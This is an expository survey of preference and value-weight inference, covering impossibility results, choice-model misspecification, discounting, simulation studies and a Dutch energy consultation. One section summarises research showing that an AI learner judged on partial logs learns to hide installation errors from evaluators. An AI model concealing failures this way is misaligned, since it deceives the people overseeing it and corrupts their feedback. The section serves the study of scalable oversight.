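The second argument is the strongest. The first is weaker because biases show up in behaviour, so the policy already contains much of the detail it relies on. The third is weaker because the long search it relies on may not be over. But the most worrying result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its negation would be nearly as simple.

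Other versions of the razor have similar problems. Preferring simple rewards favours the explanation that the driver wants nothing, while preferring simple planners favours the one in which the driver wants exactly these turns. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would still allow a mixture, in which the driver wants nothing on weekdays and exactly these turns at weekends.

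### How people read one another

People constantly work out one another's aims, and they often agree about them. A passenger who hears the driver swear at a traffic jam infers that the driver dislikes it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people share assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone. They call these beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational "normative assumptions". Introspection may supply some of them, since people know something of their own motives, but expecting other people to have similar motives is a further assumption.

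Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote some assumptions of this kind into a program and compared its inferences with people's. The program calculates which of many possible walkers would probably have taken the observed path. The walkers differ in which restaurants they like, which ones they think are open, how erratic they are and how much they overvalue immediate rewards. The program models impatience with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the degree of impatience. A person who discounts this way may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

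In one scene, a walker heading for a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop on the way. In another, the walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them two earlier visits to the café. These people rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for the first scene, and avoiding it for the second. Another 71 people without this background more often explained the scenes by a false belief or a plain preference. For example, the walker might not have known about a closer doughnut shop. The program agreed with this second group on the three most plausible kinds of explanation for each scene.

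In a third test, a walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the longer route. A model without impatience gives doughnuts as the walker's preference. The program calculated a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges chose the café. The margin of error is seven points, so the judges' result can't be distinguished from an even split. The result suggests that people don't just count choices, but it is weak evidence for the program's particular answer.

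All three tests used the opinions of outside judges as the standard, since the walkers were drawings and had no real preferences to check. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. Their program also treats the café as the true preference because the walker would choose it if impatience were removed. Someone else could hold that the walker's real preference is the one shown at the door of the doughnut shop, and the walker's path is consistent with both views.

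### When the choice model is wrong

An agent can avoid the impossibility result by adopting a choice model, but the model will be wrong in some respects. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models tolerate very little error. The logistic model tolerates a wrong guess at β, as the last section explained, but any other mistake will lead the agent to misjudge some people's preferences or find no reward that fits their behaviour. The model with a bonus for unpredictability tolerates only a wrong guess at the size of the bonus, and the model of perfect choice tolerates no mistakes.

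The errors these models don't tolerate include mistaken beliefs about risk. If a driver's estimate of how often the highway jams differs even slightly from the probability the agent uses, the agent isn't guaranteed to learn even which policy is best for the driver. The same is true if the agent has the wrong discount factor, except in trivial environments.

Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct answer only if very different rewards always lead to clearly different behaviour, and none of the three standard models meets this condition. In the logistic model with β = 0.01, for example, a driver who cares only about time takes the highway 49.9% of the time, and a driver who cares only about fuel takes it 50.2% of the time. A slight habit that the model leaves out, such as favouring right turns, could make either driver look like the other.

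Nobody would trust an estimate from a driver who chooses almost at random, so this example doesn't show how large the error typically is. The evidence on the typical error is mixed. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Hong and colleagues that, in tasks with continuous actions such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which better models of human behaviour did reduce the error.

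Impatience causes a separate problem. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, the kind with a constant factor γ. This is the only form of discounting under which a person never reverses a preference just because time has passed, and research on human choices suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefits are worth 30 one step after that. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the plan is worth

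−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so joining and exercising looks worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better. A resolute person joins and exercises anyway. A naive person joins and then goes home, and a sophisticated person sees this coming and never joins. All three have the same rewards and the same discounting.

Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts, and has the person's complete noisy policy, can still be unable to work out the right policy for a different discount function. This is true in nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, provided that the two functions treat a one-step delay differently. The result matters for an agent meant to serve the person's long-term interests, because such an agent has to plan without the person's impatience. As in the last section, knowing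 the scores of the options would reduce the ambiguity.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People can be wrong about what has happened as well as about what will happen. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study people who compare pieces of an AI system's work after seeing only part of each. In one example, an assistant installs software and the person sees only a log. If an installation fails and the assistant hides the error messages, the person may prefer the clean log to one that shows the errors. A learner that assumes the person saw everything will then learn to hide errors.

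Lang and colleagues prove that this is a general risk when the same events always produce the same log. If the learner's policy is worse than the best policy but looks better to the person, it has at least one of two faults. It may lead the person to overestimate the results more than the best policy would. Or it may give up real value to stop the person from underestimating them, for example by printing long logs that the person would rather not read.

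They then ask what a learner could recover if it knew the person's beliefs, meaning the probability the person gives to each possible course of events after seeing a given log. The return of a course of events is its total discounted reward. They assume that the person judges each log by the expected return under these beliefs and makes logistic errors when comparing logs.

To see what this leaves open, imagine a dispatcher who judges trips by their arrival times. A late arrival means either a jam or a detour, and the dispatcher gives each a 50% chance. Compared with an ordinary trip, the dispatcher values a jam at −3 and a detour at −1, so a late arrival is worth −2. Values of −5 and 1 would lead to the same comparisons, however many the dispatcher made. Now suppose that some late arrivals come with a traffic report that raises the chance of a jam to 80%. These are worth −2.6, and the learner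 has two equations:

0.5J + 0.5D = −2 and 0.8J + 0.2D = −2.6

The only solution is J = −3 and D = −1.

In general, the comparisons determine the returns up to an added constant and what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, ker B ∩ im Γ. B is the table of the person's beliefs, and ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero whatever the person sees. Γ converts rewards for single states into returns for whole sequences, and im Γ contains the returns that some assignment of rewards could produce. A change goes undetected only if it belongs to both sets. If zero is the only such change, the comparisons determine the best policy. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that the ambiguity doesn't depend on the true returns, so someone who knew the person's beliefs could calculate it before collecting any comparisons.

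Some ambiguity remains in the software example. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the comparisons determine only the average value of the two cases. A reward function that assigns a high value to switching them off fits the comparisons equally well. The ambiguity disappears in a second example, where an empty log could mean either a silent success or a skipped step.

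Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on four versions of these examples, using a simulated evaluator. The learner that did not account for the evaluator's limited view never found the best policy. The learner that was given the evaluator's beliefs found it three times, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. This is more encouraging than the results on nearly correct choice models, but it assumes the logistic model is exactly right. The guarantee is also weak when different observations lead to nearly the same beliefs. If the traffic report had raised the chance of a jam only from 50% to 51%, a tiny error in the 51% figure would have caused a large error in the estimate of the dispatcher's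 values.

Nobody could write down a person's beliefs about every detail of a complicated task, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what the person expects about the features that matter to them. For value weights, those features are the alignment scores. The agent would need to know how well the driver thinks each route serves each value, and it can ask the driver this.

### Which assumptions to accept

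The mildest useful assumption may be that people take the best option more often than any other. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, under this assumption, a learner using the logistic model will find the best policy given enough data, even if the model is otherwise wrong. But finding the best policy doesn't determine anyone's weights, and the assumption fails for the driver with the false belief about fuel, who may take the worse route nearly every day.

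A stronger assumption is that careful choices show what people want better than impulsive ones do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, recommend this assumption to designers of recommendation software. They use the term "inversion problem" for any task whose goal depends on a mental state that the data don't measure and that must be inferred from behaviour. Their example is a pantry that restocks itself by tracking what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and so buys only small bags, but the pantry detects how quickly they run out and orders large ones. More data would improve the pantry's predictions of what the owner will eat, but not its estimate of what the owner wants.

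Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook, which found that the news feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race, even after allowing for how interested users said they were in the posts. The feature that suggests new friends, where users choose more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern. They propose comparing quick responses, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as reading to the end or commenting. Companies could also ask a small group what they really want, learn how the answers relate to behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else.

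All this depends on a normative assumption, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. They define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and say that nobody can hope to measure "true" preferences. Most people would probably accept this definition for choices about Doritos, but it is more doubtful where deliberation mainly gives people time to think of a respectable answer.

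Schwarzer and colleagues try to avoid choice models. They train a program on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, and prove that with enough data it makes the best possible estimates, as long as the people it is later used on behave like those in the examples. To estimate value weights this way, someone has to know the weights in the examples. A researcher could assign them, for example by telling volunteers to drive as if only fuel mattered, but would then be assuming that people make the same errors when pursuing an assigned goal as when pursuing their own.

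Stated reasons are a different kind of evidence. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet after he has been betting confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites in this situation. Knowing the steps of her reasoning would let us tell them apart, provided that those steps mean what they appear to mean.

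A written reason shows the agent some of those steps. If the driver on the city route writes "it burns less fuel", the agent learns that the driver cares about fuel and is wrong about the route, so it should drop its conclusion that w is above 8/11. It still doesn't know how much fuel matters to the driver, because drivers with very different weights would take this route and could give this reason.

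Writing a reason is also behaviour, so the impossibility result covers it, because some planner would make a person write that sentence whatever the person wanted. The agent has to assume that people usually know their reasons and report them honestly. This assumption seems plausible for a choice of route, but less so when the reason flatters the person or when the person acted out of habit and thought of the reason afterwards. The agent can partly test the assumption by showing the driver the true fuel figures. A driver who believes the figures and switches to the highway probably has a w below 8/11, the opposite of what the agent first inferred.

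## Simulations in which the true weights are known

Researchers can compare estimated weights directly with true ones only in a simulation, but the programmer also decides most of what was uncertain in the last two sections. An artificial driver has fixed weights on a complete list of values, knows the facts about every road, considers every route, and chooses by a rule the programmer wrote. A method that fails under these conditions will probably fail with people too, but success may depend on the conditions themselves.

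### Learning what values mean, then how much they count

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call their task value system learning and divide it into two steps. In the first, experts compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time and give each pair a number between 0 and 1. This number measures how strongly one trajectory is preferable, not how often someone would choose it, though it comes from applying the logistic formula with β = 1 to the two alignment scores on that value. For the two routes in the running example, an expert on efficiency should answer 0.57 in favour of the city route, and an expert on sustainability 0.69 in favour of the highway. A neural network then scores every step of a trajectory and is trained until the totals reproduce the experts' numbers.

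Few real experts could tell a score of 0.57 from one of 0.60. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that experts could instead rate each trajectory on a scale, and the program could convert each pair of ratings into a score. Comparing a trajectory rated 4 with one rated 3 would always give 0.73, so the choice of scale would affect the scores and therefore the weights.

In the second step, the learner uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning to estimate one person's weights from their behaviour. It starts with arbitrary weights and calculates how often someone with those weights would take each action in each situation. It compares these frequencies with the observed person's, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

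Besides the shared meanings and non-negative additive weights described in the first section, the method makes two assumptions. The first is that a trajectory's score on a value is the sum of its steps' scores, which does not hold for a driver who minds only the worst traffic jam of the trip. The second is that people choose rationally by the weighted sum and let other considerations decide only between tied options. A driver who makes a detour to pick up a child violates this second assumption.

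### Firefighters

The first experiment simulates firefighters in a burning high-rise. Their two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even under hard conditions. The simulation has 1,200 possible situations, which differ, for example, in the intensity of the fire and the state of the equipment. In a building the firefighter doesn't know well, gathering information scores 1.0 on professionalism and −0.5 on proximity, while containing the fire scores 0.8 and 0.2. Based on these immediate scores alone, only a firefighter with a weight above 0.78 on professionalism would gather information first.

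Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 simulated expert comparisons for each value. They then tried to recover six pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2, and repeated each experiment ten times. When the learner used the true scores, its average estimates were correct to three decimal places. When it used the scores from the first step, which contained small errors, no weight was off by more than 0.002. The estimated weights also put over 99% of randomly chosen pairs of trajectories in the right order.

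These results confirm the theory in favourable conditions. The firefighters choose each action with a probability that rises with its expected reward, and the learner assumes the same rule. The learner also has each firefighter's complete policy instead of a sample of trajectories, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. Noisy behaviour should reveal the weights when the scores and the choice rule are known.

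Estimating the weights would be much harder from a small sample. Over 1,000 trajectories, firefighters with weights of (0.4, 0.6) averaged 4.53 on professionalism and 3.28 on proximity, while those with weights of (0.6, 0.4) averaged 4.64 and 3.15. The two groups rank the values in opposite order, but their average scores differ by only 2% and 4%, so someone who watched a few fires could easily miss the difference.

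### Roadworld

The second experiment, Roadworld, uses a map of part of Shanghai with 714 road segments. Its simulated drivers have three values: sustainability (using little fuel), comfort and efficiency (taking little time). Each segment has penalties for time, fuel and discomfort, calculated by multiplying its length by a figure for the type of road. For the same length, a primary road has penalties of 14 for time, 12 for fuel and 30 for discomfort, and a residential street has penalties of 67, 20 and 1. Primary roads therefore save time and fuel but are less comfortable. The drivers always take the best route according to their own weights.

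Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested ten sets of weights. In every run, the learner found weights that reproduced the driver's routes from every starting point, apart from ties between equally good routes. But the weights were sometimes wrong. The table shows five of the ten sets, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. The last column gives the share of random pairs of trajectories that the estimated weights ranked correctly.

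| True weights | Average estimate | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | 99.2% |
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0, 0.67, 0.33) | (0.127, 0.695, 0.178) | 98.3% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about fuel at all and gives efficiency twice the weight of comfort. The estimate gives fuel 15% of the weight and puts efficiency barely ahead of comfort. As a description of this driver it is poor, but the routes it produces score almost the same as the driver's own:

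| Weights used to choose routes | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (0, 0.33, 0.67) | −6.798 | −8.991 | −4.819 |
| Estimated (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | −6.795 | −8.858 | −4.817 |
| True (0, 0, 1) | −6.664 | −9.465 | −4.722 |
| Estimated (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | −6.663 | −9.332 | −4.718 |

The only visible gap is in comfort. It is 0.133 for both drivers, although the second driver's estimated weights were almost exactly right, so errors in the weights don't explain it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute such gaps to random starting points and ties.

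A better algorithm would probably not have helped much, because drivers with different weights can make nearly indistinguishable trips. The driver with equal weights averages −6.796, −8.993 and −4.819 on the three values. The driver with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), who gives no weight to sustainability, averages within 0.002 of those figures on every value.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues blame the correlation between fuel and time, which lets weight move from one to the other without changing the routes. The drivers' perfect consistency may also contribute, because each route remains best over a range of weights. The learner stops adjusting once its frequencies match the driver's, so it can stop anywhere in that range. Only the firefighters made errors, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much of the problem comes from correlation.

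The weights of the driver who cares only about time were easier to estimate, perhaps because the method does not allow negative weights. This driver's true weights for fuel and comfort are zero, so estimates of them can only be too high.

An observer who had only the drivers' trips would count both rows as complete successes. The difference appears in comparisons between routes that the driver would never take, where the estimated weights misrank 5% of the random pairs for one driver and 0.8% for the other. These errors would also matter if the options changed. Suppose a new option is one point better on sustainability, 0.3 worse on efficiency and equal on comfort. The estimated weights make it a slight improvement (0.148 − 0.3 × 0.447 = 0.014), but the true weights make it a loss of 0.2, because the driver gets nothing from saving fuel.

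The estimates recovered the order of the weights more accurately than their values. In all six sets where the three true weights differ, the average estimate has them in the right order. These are averages over ten runs, however, so some individual runs may have got the order wrong.

### Grouping people who share weights

A real person won't supply a complete policy, and may make only a few choices. One remedy is to combine choices from several people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* introduced a method that sorts people into groups and estimates one set of weights for each group, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extended it to sequences of actions. Both methods are meant mainly to describe a whole society compactly.

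The program repeatedly assigns each person to the group whose weights reproduce the most of that person's choices, then refits each group's weights to its members' choices. This process can settle on a poor grouping, so the program keeps several candidate groupings and occasionally changes one at random.

The program learns the scores at the same time as the weights, because people say only which of two options serves a value better, not by how much. An example from the 2025 paper shows why the two can't always be separated. Three options score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) on two values, and a person prefers them in that order. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this order. If the third option scored (0.3, 0.7) instead, it would rank the same on each value, but no weights would reproduce the order. The program can therefore adjust the scores until some weights fit the person's choices. This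 improves predictions but makes the weights harder to interpret, because they depend on scores that were partly fitted to the same choices.

Two measures describe how good a grouping is. Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their group's weights reproduce, averaged over everyone. If a group's weights reproduce eight of one member's ten choices and all ten of another's, representativeness for the two is 0.9. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. A grouping with one group per person could be very representative, but it would have low conciseness if two people wanted nearly the same things.

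The 2026 study tested the method on two simulated societies:

| Society | Members | True sets of weights | Groups found | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters (a smaller version) | 15 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 96.8% |
| Cars balancing achievement, safety and comfort | 28 | 14 | 4 to 6 | 90.8% |

The researchers measured representativeness on comparisons they held back from the initial training data. A version of the method that used a fixed set of comparisons and asked no new questions during training reached 91.5% and 77.1%.

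The method can achieve high representativeness without finding everyone's weights. At least eight of the 14 true sets of weights in the car society had no group of their own, although the settings allowed up to 15 groups. Those who held them were assigned compromise weights that predicted most of their answers. In some runs the method also found two groups with different weights whose members would behave identically, as in Roadworld.

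The simulated people also answered far more questions than real people would. With the published settings, 11 of the 15 firefighters each judge 300 pairs of trajectories, and the program repeats this 400 times. Each firefighter therefore judges about 88,000 pairs, saying which trajectory in each pair is better on each value and which is better overall. The researchers list reducing the number of questions as future work.

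### Swiss train passengers

The 2025 study can show how grouping works with little data, but it used real choices, so its estimated weights can't be checked against the true ones. In a Swiss survey, 388 people each made nine choices between two train journeys. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. A single set of weights for everyone reproduced 80.7% of the choices, and a separate set for each of three groups reproduced 84.5%.

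| Average group size | Time | Cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

The small rise is weak evidence for three groups, because each person joins whichever group fits best, and adding groups tends to improve the fit even if they mean little. Better evidence comes from information the program never used. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that put time first, compared with 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the group that put cost first, compared with 8% overall. But these differences may reflect the trips more than the people. Someone whose employer pays for the ticket can put time first on that trip, and may put cost first at the weekend.

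The large weight on comfort is doubtful. The researchers counted a journey as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28% of the choices, a journey was better on only one of these, and the program could then assign any comfort score. The researchers suspect that it assigned scores that fitted choices made for other reasons.

They also let the program depart further from the stated meanings of the values. It then reproduced 86.4% of the choices with three groups, but none of the groups gave time the most weight, and the largest split its weight almost equally between cost and comfort. A model that did not use values at all reproduced 96.4% of the choices. The weights therefore depend heavily on how closely the program must follow the stated meanings, and the versions that fit better were harder to interpret.

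### What one person gains or loses

A group's weight can improve the estimate for a person whose own choices carry little information. Suppose every trip offers half a point of efficiency in exchange for half a point of sustainability, and the learner knows that β is 3. For a driver with w = 0.5, an estimate from nine trips has a typical error of about 0.22. Using a group weight of 0.6 instead gives an error of 0.1. The driver would need about 45 trips before an individual estimate became more accurate than that. If the group's weight were 0.9, three trips would be enough.

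In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off with simulated users who labelled simulated robots' movements as good or bad. When labels were few and noisy, control policies trained for groups did better than policies trained for individuals on all of the study's three measures of social welfare. They also did better than one policy for everyone. These measures evaluate the robots' behaviour for the users as a whole, so they don't show that every user gained or that anyone's weights were estimated correctly.

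The learner may also assign a driver to the wrong group. Suppose half the drivers have w = 0.3 and half have w = 0.7, and the trips and β are as before. A driver with w = 0.7 takes the faster route 65% of the time. After nine trips, about 18% of drivers will have behaved more like the other group, so the learner will rank their values in the wrong order.

Estimates are most at risk of being wrong for people with unusual weights, because there may be no group for people like them. *PAFO* (2026), a study of reward models for chatbots, explains that a model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences and represent less common ones poorly. It proposes training the model further on the minority's data, but this requires knowing who belongs to the minority. Because small groups have too little data of their own, Kim and colleagues let every user have a small influence on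 the groups they don't belong to. This makes a small group's estimate more stable but pulls it towards everyone else's.

Other methods share information between people without giving everyone in a group the same weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns a set of features from many users and then fits a short list of personal weights for each new user. The features are learned, so they may not correspond to values the person would recognise.

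*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) analyses answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The model assumes that respondents' weights vary around their group's average, and it estimates the individual weights, the group average and the amount of variation together.

In a simple version of this approach, the estimate is a weighted average of the person's data and the group's mean, and the person's data count for more as they accumulate. Suppose the driver with w = 0.5 belongs to a group whose weights vary around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. After nine trips, the driver's data would have only 17% of the influence, and the estimate would typically be about 0.83. After 900 trips, the data would have 95% of the influence, and the estimate would be about 0.52. A method that gave every member the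 group's weights would still estimate this driver's weight as 0.9.

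## A Dutch energy survey: choices combined with written reasons

Unlike simulated drivers, real people can explain their choices in writing. In 2022 Siebert and colleagues used a Dutch survey on energy policy to test whether such explanations improve estimates of people's value rankings. Liscio and colleagues revised and extended the analysis in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Both teams compared their estimates with the opinions of two outside judges.

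### The survey

In April and May 2020, 1,376 people took part in a consultation for the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, which hoped to avoid the public resistance that earlier sustainable-energy projects had met. Participants divided 100 points among six policies that the organisers had developed with 45 citizens. They could then write a motivation for each policy they had given points to. Of the participants, 876 wrote a total of 3,229 motivations, and the other 500 gave only points.

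Four readers labelled the values they found in the motivations and agreed on a list of 18. The list comes from a master's thesis, Kaptein's *Participatory Value Evaluation as a Tool for Value Extraction and Opinion Mining* (2020). Siebert, Liscio and their co-workers kept five values that had at least 250 mentions each:

- **Cost-effectiveness:** spending money well and keeping costs down.
- **Nature and landscape:** protecting the environment and the Frisian landscape.
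- **Leadership:** having a person or organisation clearly in charge.
- **Cooperation:** working together on a goal.
- **Self-determination:** residents making and carrying out their own decisions about renewable energy.

The table shows how many points each policy received on average, and how often its motivations mentioned each value. Counts of 20 or more are in bold because the methods below use that threshold.

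| Policy | Average points | Cost | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | **90** | **50** | **349** | **80** | **35** |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | **85** | **29** | **40** | **131** | **305** |
| 3. The market decides | 9.39 | **102** | 11 | **42** | **35** | 7 |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | **85** | **269** | 13 | 17 | 8 |
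| 5. Energy storage for the whole country | 12.96 | **89** | **27** | 11 | 13 | **20** |
| 6. Become a major energy supplier | 4.71 | **58** | **47** | 3 | **31** | 16 |

The average points add up to only 93, so some participants may have left points unspent.

The five values account for 2,098 of the 4,433 labels, or 47%. At least 1,131 motivations, about a third, therefore mention none of the five. A resident who wrote only about trust, or about sharing the burdens fairly, gave a reason the methods can't use. On average, each person who wrote motivations mentioned the five values 2.4 times in total, which is little evidence for ranking that person's values.

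### Why put reasons before choices

The case for relying on written reasons comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that valuing something is more than wanting it. We can value a colleague's leadership skills, for example, without wanting them for ourselves. Scheffler holds that people who value something treat it as a reason when deciding what to do in relevant situations.

Siebert and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who values online privacy. When her friends discuss sharing sensitive pictures with a large group, Alice will bring up privacy. She may still post a photo of her own conference talk, because there she cares more about social recognition. But someone who never considers privacy when making decisions probably doesn't value it.

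Siebert and Liscio's teams infer that if people weighed their values before choosing, the values that influenced them should appear in their explanations. So most of the teams' methods that combine points and explanations prioritize the explanation when the two conflict.

This inference goes further than Scheffler's account, which describes a lasting disposition. A short comment on one policy can easily leave out a value that the writer holds. The account also doesn't imply that the values people mention matter more to them than the ones they leave out. Alice, for example, would mention privacy to her friends but could still rank it below recognition.

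People may also mention a value because the policy brings it to mind. In the survey, 76% of mentions of leadership came in explanations of "the municipality takes the lead", and 78% of mentions of self-determination came in explanations of "residents do it themselves". Some of these explanations may mostly restate the policy.

Another objection is that people often choose first and find reasons afterwards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral choices rest on intuition rather than reasoning. Liscio and colleagues reply that they treat valuing as deliberation to support public participation and make it more legitimate, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. This reply is reasonable if a council wants to know which justifications its citizens would offer in public. It is less convincing if an agent will use the ranking to act for someone, because a reason invented after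 the choice may poorly predict what that person wants next.

People who sincerely say they care about the environment may not act accordingly. Economists often take this as a reason to trust choices over words. That argument has less force in this survey, because participants give up nothing when they divide points. The points and the written reasons are both things people said, so neither shows what they would do if they had to pay for the policy.

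Liscio and colleagues accept that a conflict between points and reasons can have several causes. The agent may have misread the text, the person may have different assumptions about which values a policy serves, or the person may really be inconsistent. Giving priority to the reasons is sensible if the person's assumptions differ, but it makes the error worse if the agent misread the text. If the person is inconsistent, it is unclear which ranking would be correct.

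### What the points show on their own

The simplest estimate, method C, uses only the participant's points. It also needs a value-option matrix, and Liscio and colleagues start with the same one for every participant. A value counts as relevant to a policy if at least 20 motivations for that policy mention it, so each bold number in the table becomes a 1 and every other number a 0. A value's score is the total number of points the person gave to the policies for which it is relevant.

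Suppose a resident gives the six policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all of them, so it scores 100. Nature is relevant to every policy except the third, so it scores 90. Leadership and cooperation both score 30 + 40 + 10 = 80, and self-determination scores 30 + 40 = 70. The estimated ranking puts cost-effectiveness first, nature second, leadership and cooperation tied for third, and self-determination last.

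Cost-effectiveness comes first, or ties for first, for every participant, because no other value can collect more points than one that is relevant to every policy. Under the additive model from the first section, however, if all the policies serve cost-effectiveness equally well, the points can't show how much a person cares about cost, just as choices between routes with the same net climb can't show how much a person cares about climbing. The ranking should therefore leave the place of cost-effectiveness open. The residents who mentioned costs presumably thought that some policies were cheaper than others, but a matrix of ones and zeros can't represent this.

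The matrix restricts the rest of the ranking too. Let c₃ be the points given to policy 3, and so on. For anyone who spends all 100 points, the scores are:

- nature: 100 − c₃
- cooperation: 100 − c₄ − c₅
- leadership: 100 − c₄ − c₅ − c₆
- self-determination: 100 − c₃ − c₄ − c₆

Leadership can therefore never rank above cooperation, and self-determination can never rank above nature. Since cost-effectiveness can never rank below any other value, the matrix fixes the order of six of the ten pairs of values, apart from ties, before anyone takes the survey.

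Points for policies 1 and 2 raise all five scores equally, so they don't affect the order. On average, participants gave these two policies more than half of their points. A resident who gives all their points to "the municipality takes the lead" gets a five-way tie, and so does one who gives them all to "residents do it themselves", although the two seem to want opposite things.

Small changes to the matrix can also change the result. The 2022 version marked cooperation as relevant to policy 4, although only 17 motivations mentioned it and the threshold was 20. Liscio and colleagues changed the entry to 0. If they had kept it, the resident's score for cooperation would be 100 instead of 80, tied with cost-effectiveness for first place. Raising the threshold to 50 mentions would also move cooperation up, from joint third to second.

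Liscio and colleagues say that other starting matrices could be equally valid. An agent could base one on an earlier consultation, the policy-makers' own estimate, the person's account of their values, or an estimate for the person's demographic group.

### Adding the written reasons

**Method M** counts how often the person's motivations mention each value and does not use the points. If someone mentions only self-determination, that value ranks first and the other four are tied.

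**Method TB** keeps the ranking from the points and uses the motivations only to break ties. In the example, leadership and cooperation tie at 80. If the resident mentions cooperation in any motivation but never leadership, cooperation moves ahead.

**Method MC** gives the motivations priority over the points. It looks for cases where a value the person mentions in explaining a policy ranks below values they don't mention. It treats this conflict as a mistake about how the person sees the policy, so it assumes that the unmentioned values had nothing to do with their support for it, changes those values' entries for the policy from 1 to 0, and recalculates the scores.

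The table shows what happens to the resident's scores if the resident gives only one reason.

| Reason given | Cost | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Self-determination, for policy 2 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Self-determination, for policy 4 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

A single comment about policy 2 moves self-determination from last place to first, because the 40 points for that policy no longer count towards any other value. The ranking would be reasonable if the comment gave the resident's main reason for supporting the policy, but the resident may have just written the first reason that came to mind.

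The same comment about policy 4 has a stranger effect. The matrix doesn't list self-determination as relevant to policy 4, and MC can't add it because MC only turns ones into zeros. Self-determination, which the resident mentioned, therefore gains no points and stays in joint last place. Leadership and cooperation, which the resident didn't mention, rise to joint first because cost-effectiveness loses 20 points.

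The published descriptions of MC also differ. According to the prose, MC lowers a value only if none of the person's motivations mention it. The pseudocode omits this condition and lowers every value that ranks above the one mentioned. Suppose the resident cites self-determination for policy 2 and cost-effectiveness for policy 1. Cost-effectiveness keeps its 100 points and stays first under the prose rule, but under the pseudocode it drops to 60, behind self-determination at 70. If the resident cited both values for policy 2, the pseudocode would even mark cost-effectiveness as irrelevant to a policy that the resident had supported partly because of its cost. Liscio and colleagues have released their code, which should show which rule they ran.

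**Method MO** compares the motivations for different policies. Suppose the resident supports policy 1 because of leadership and policy 2 because of self-determination. The first reason suggests that leadership matters more to the resident than self-determination, and the second suggests the opposite. MO resolves the conflict by treating each value as relevant only to the policy for which the resident mentioned it, so it removes self-determination from policy 1 and leadership from policy 2.

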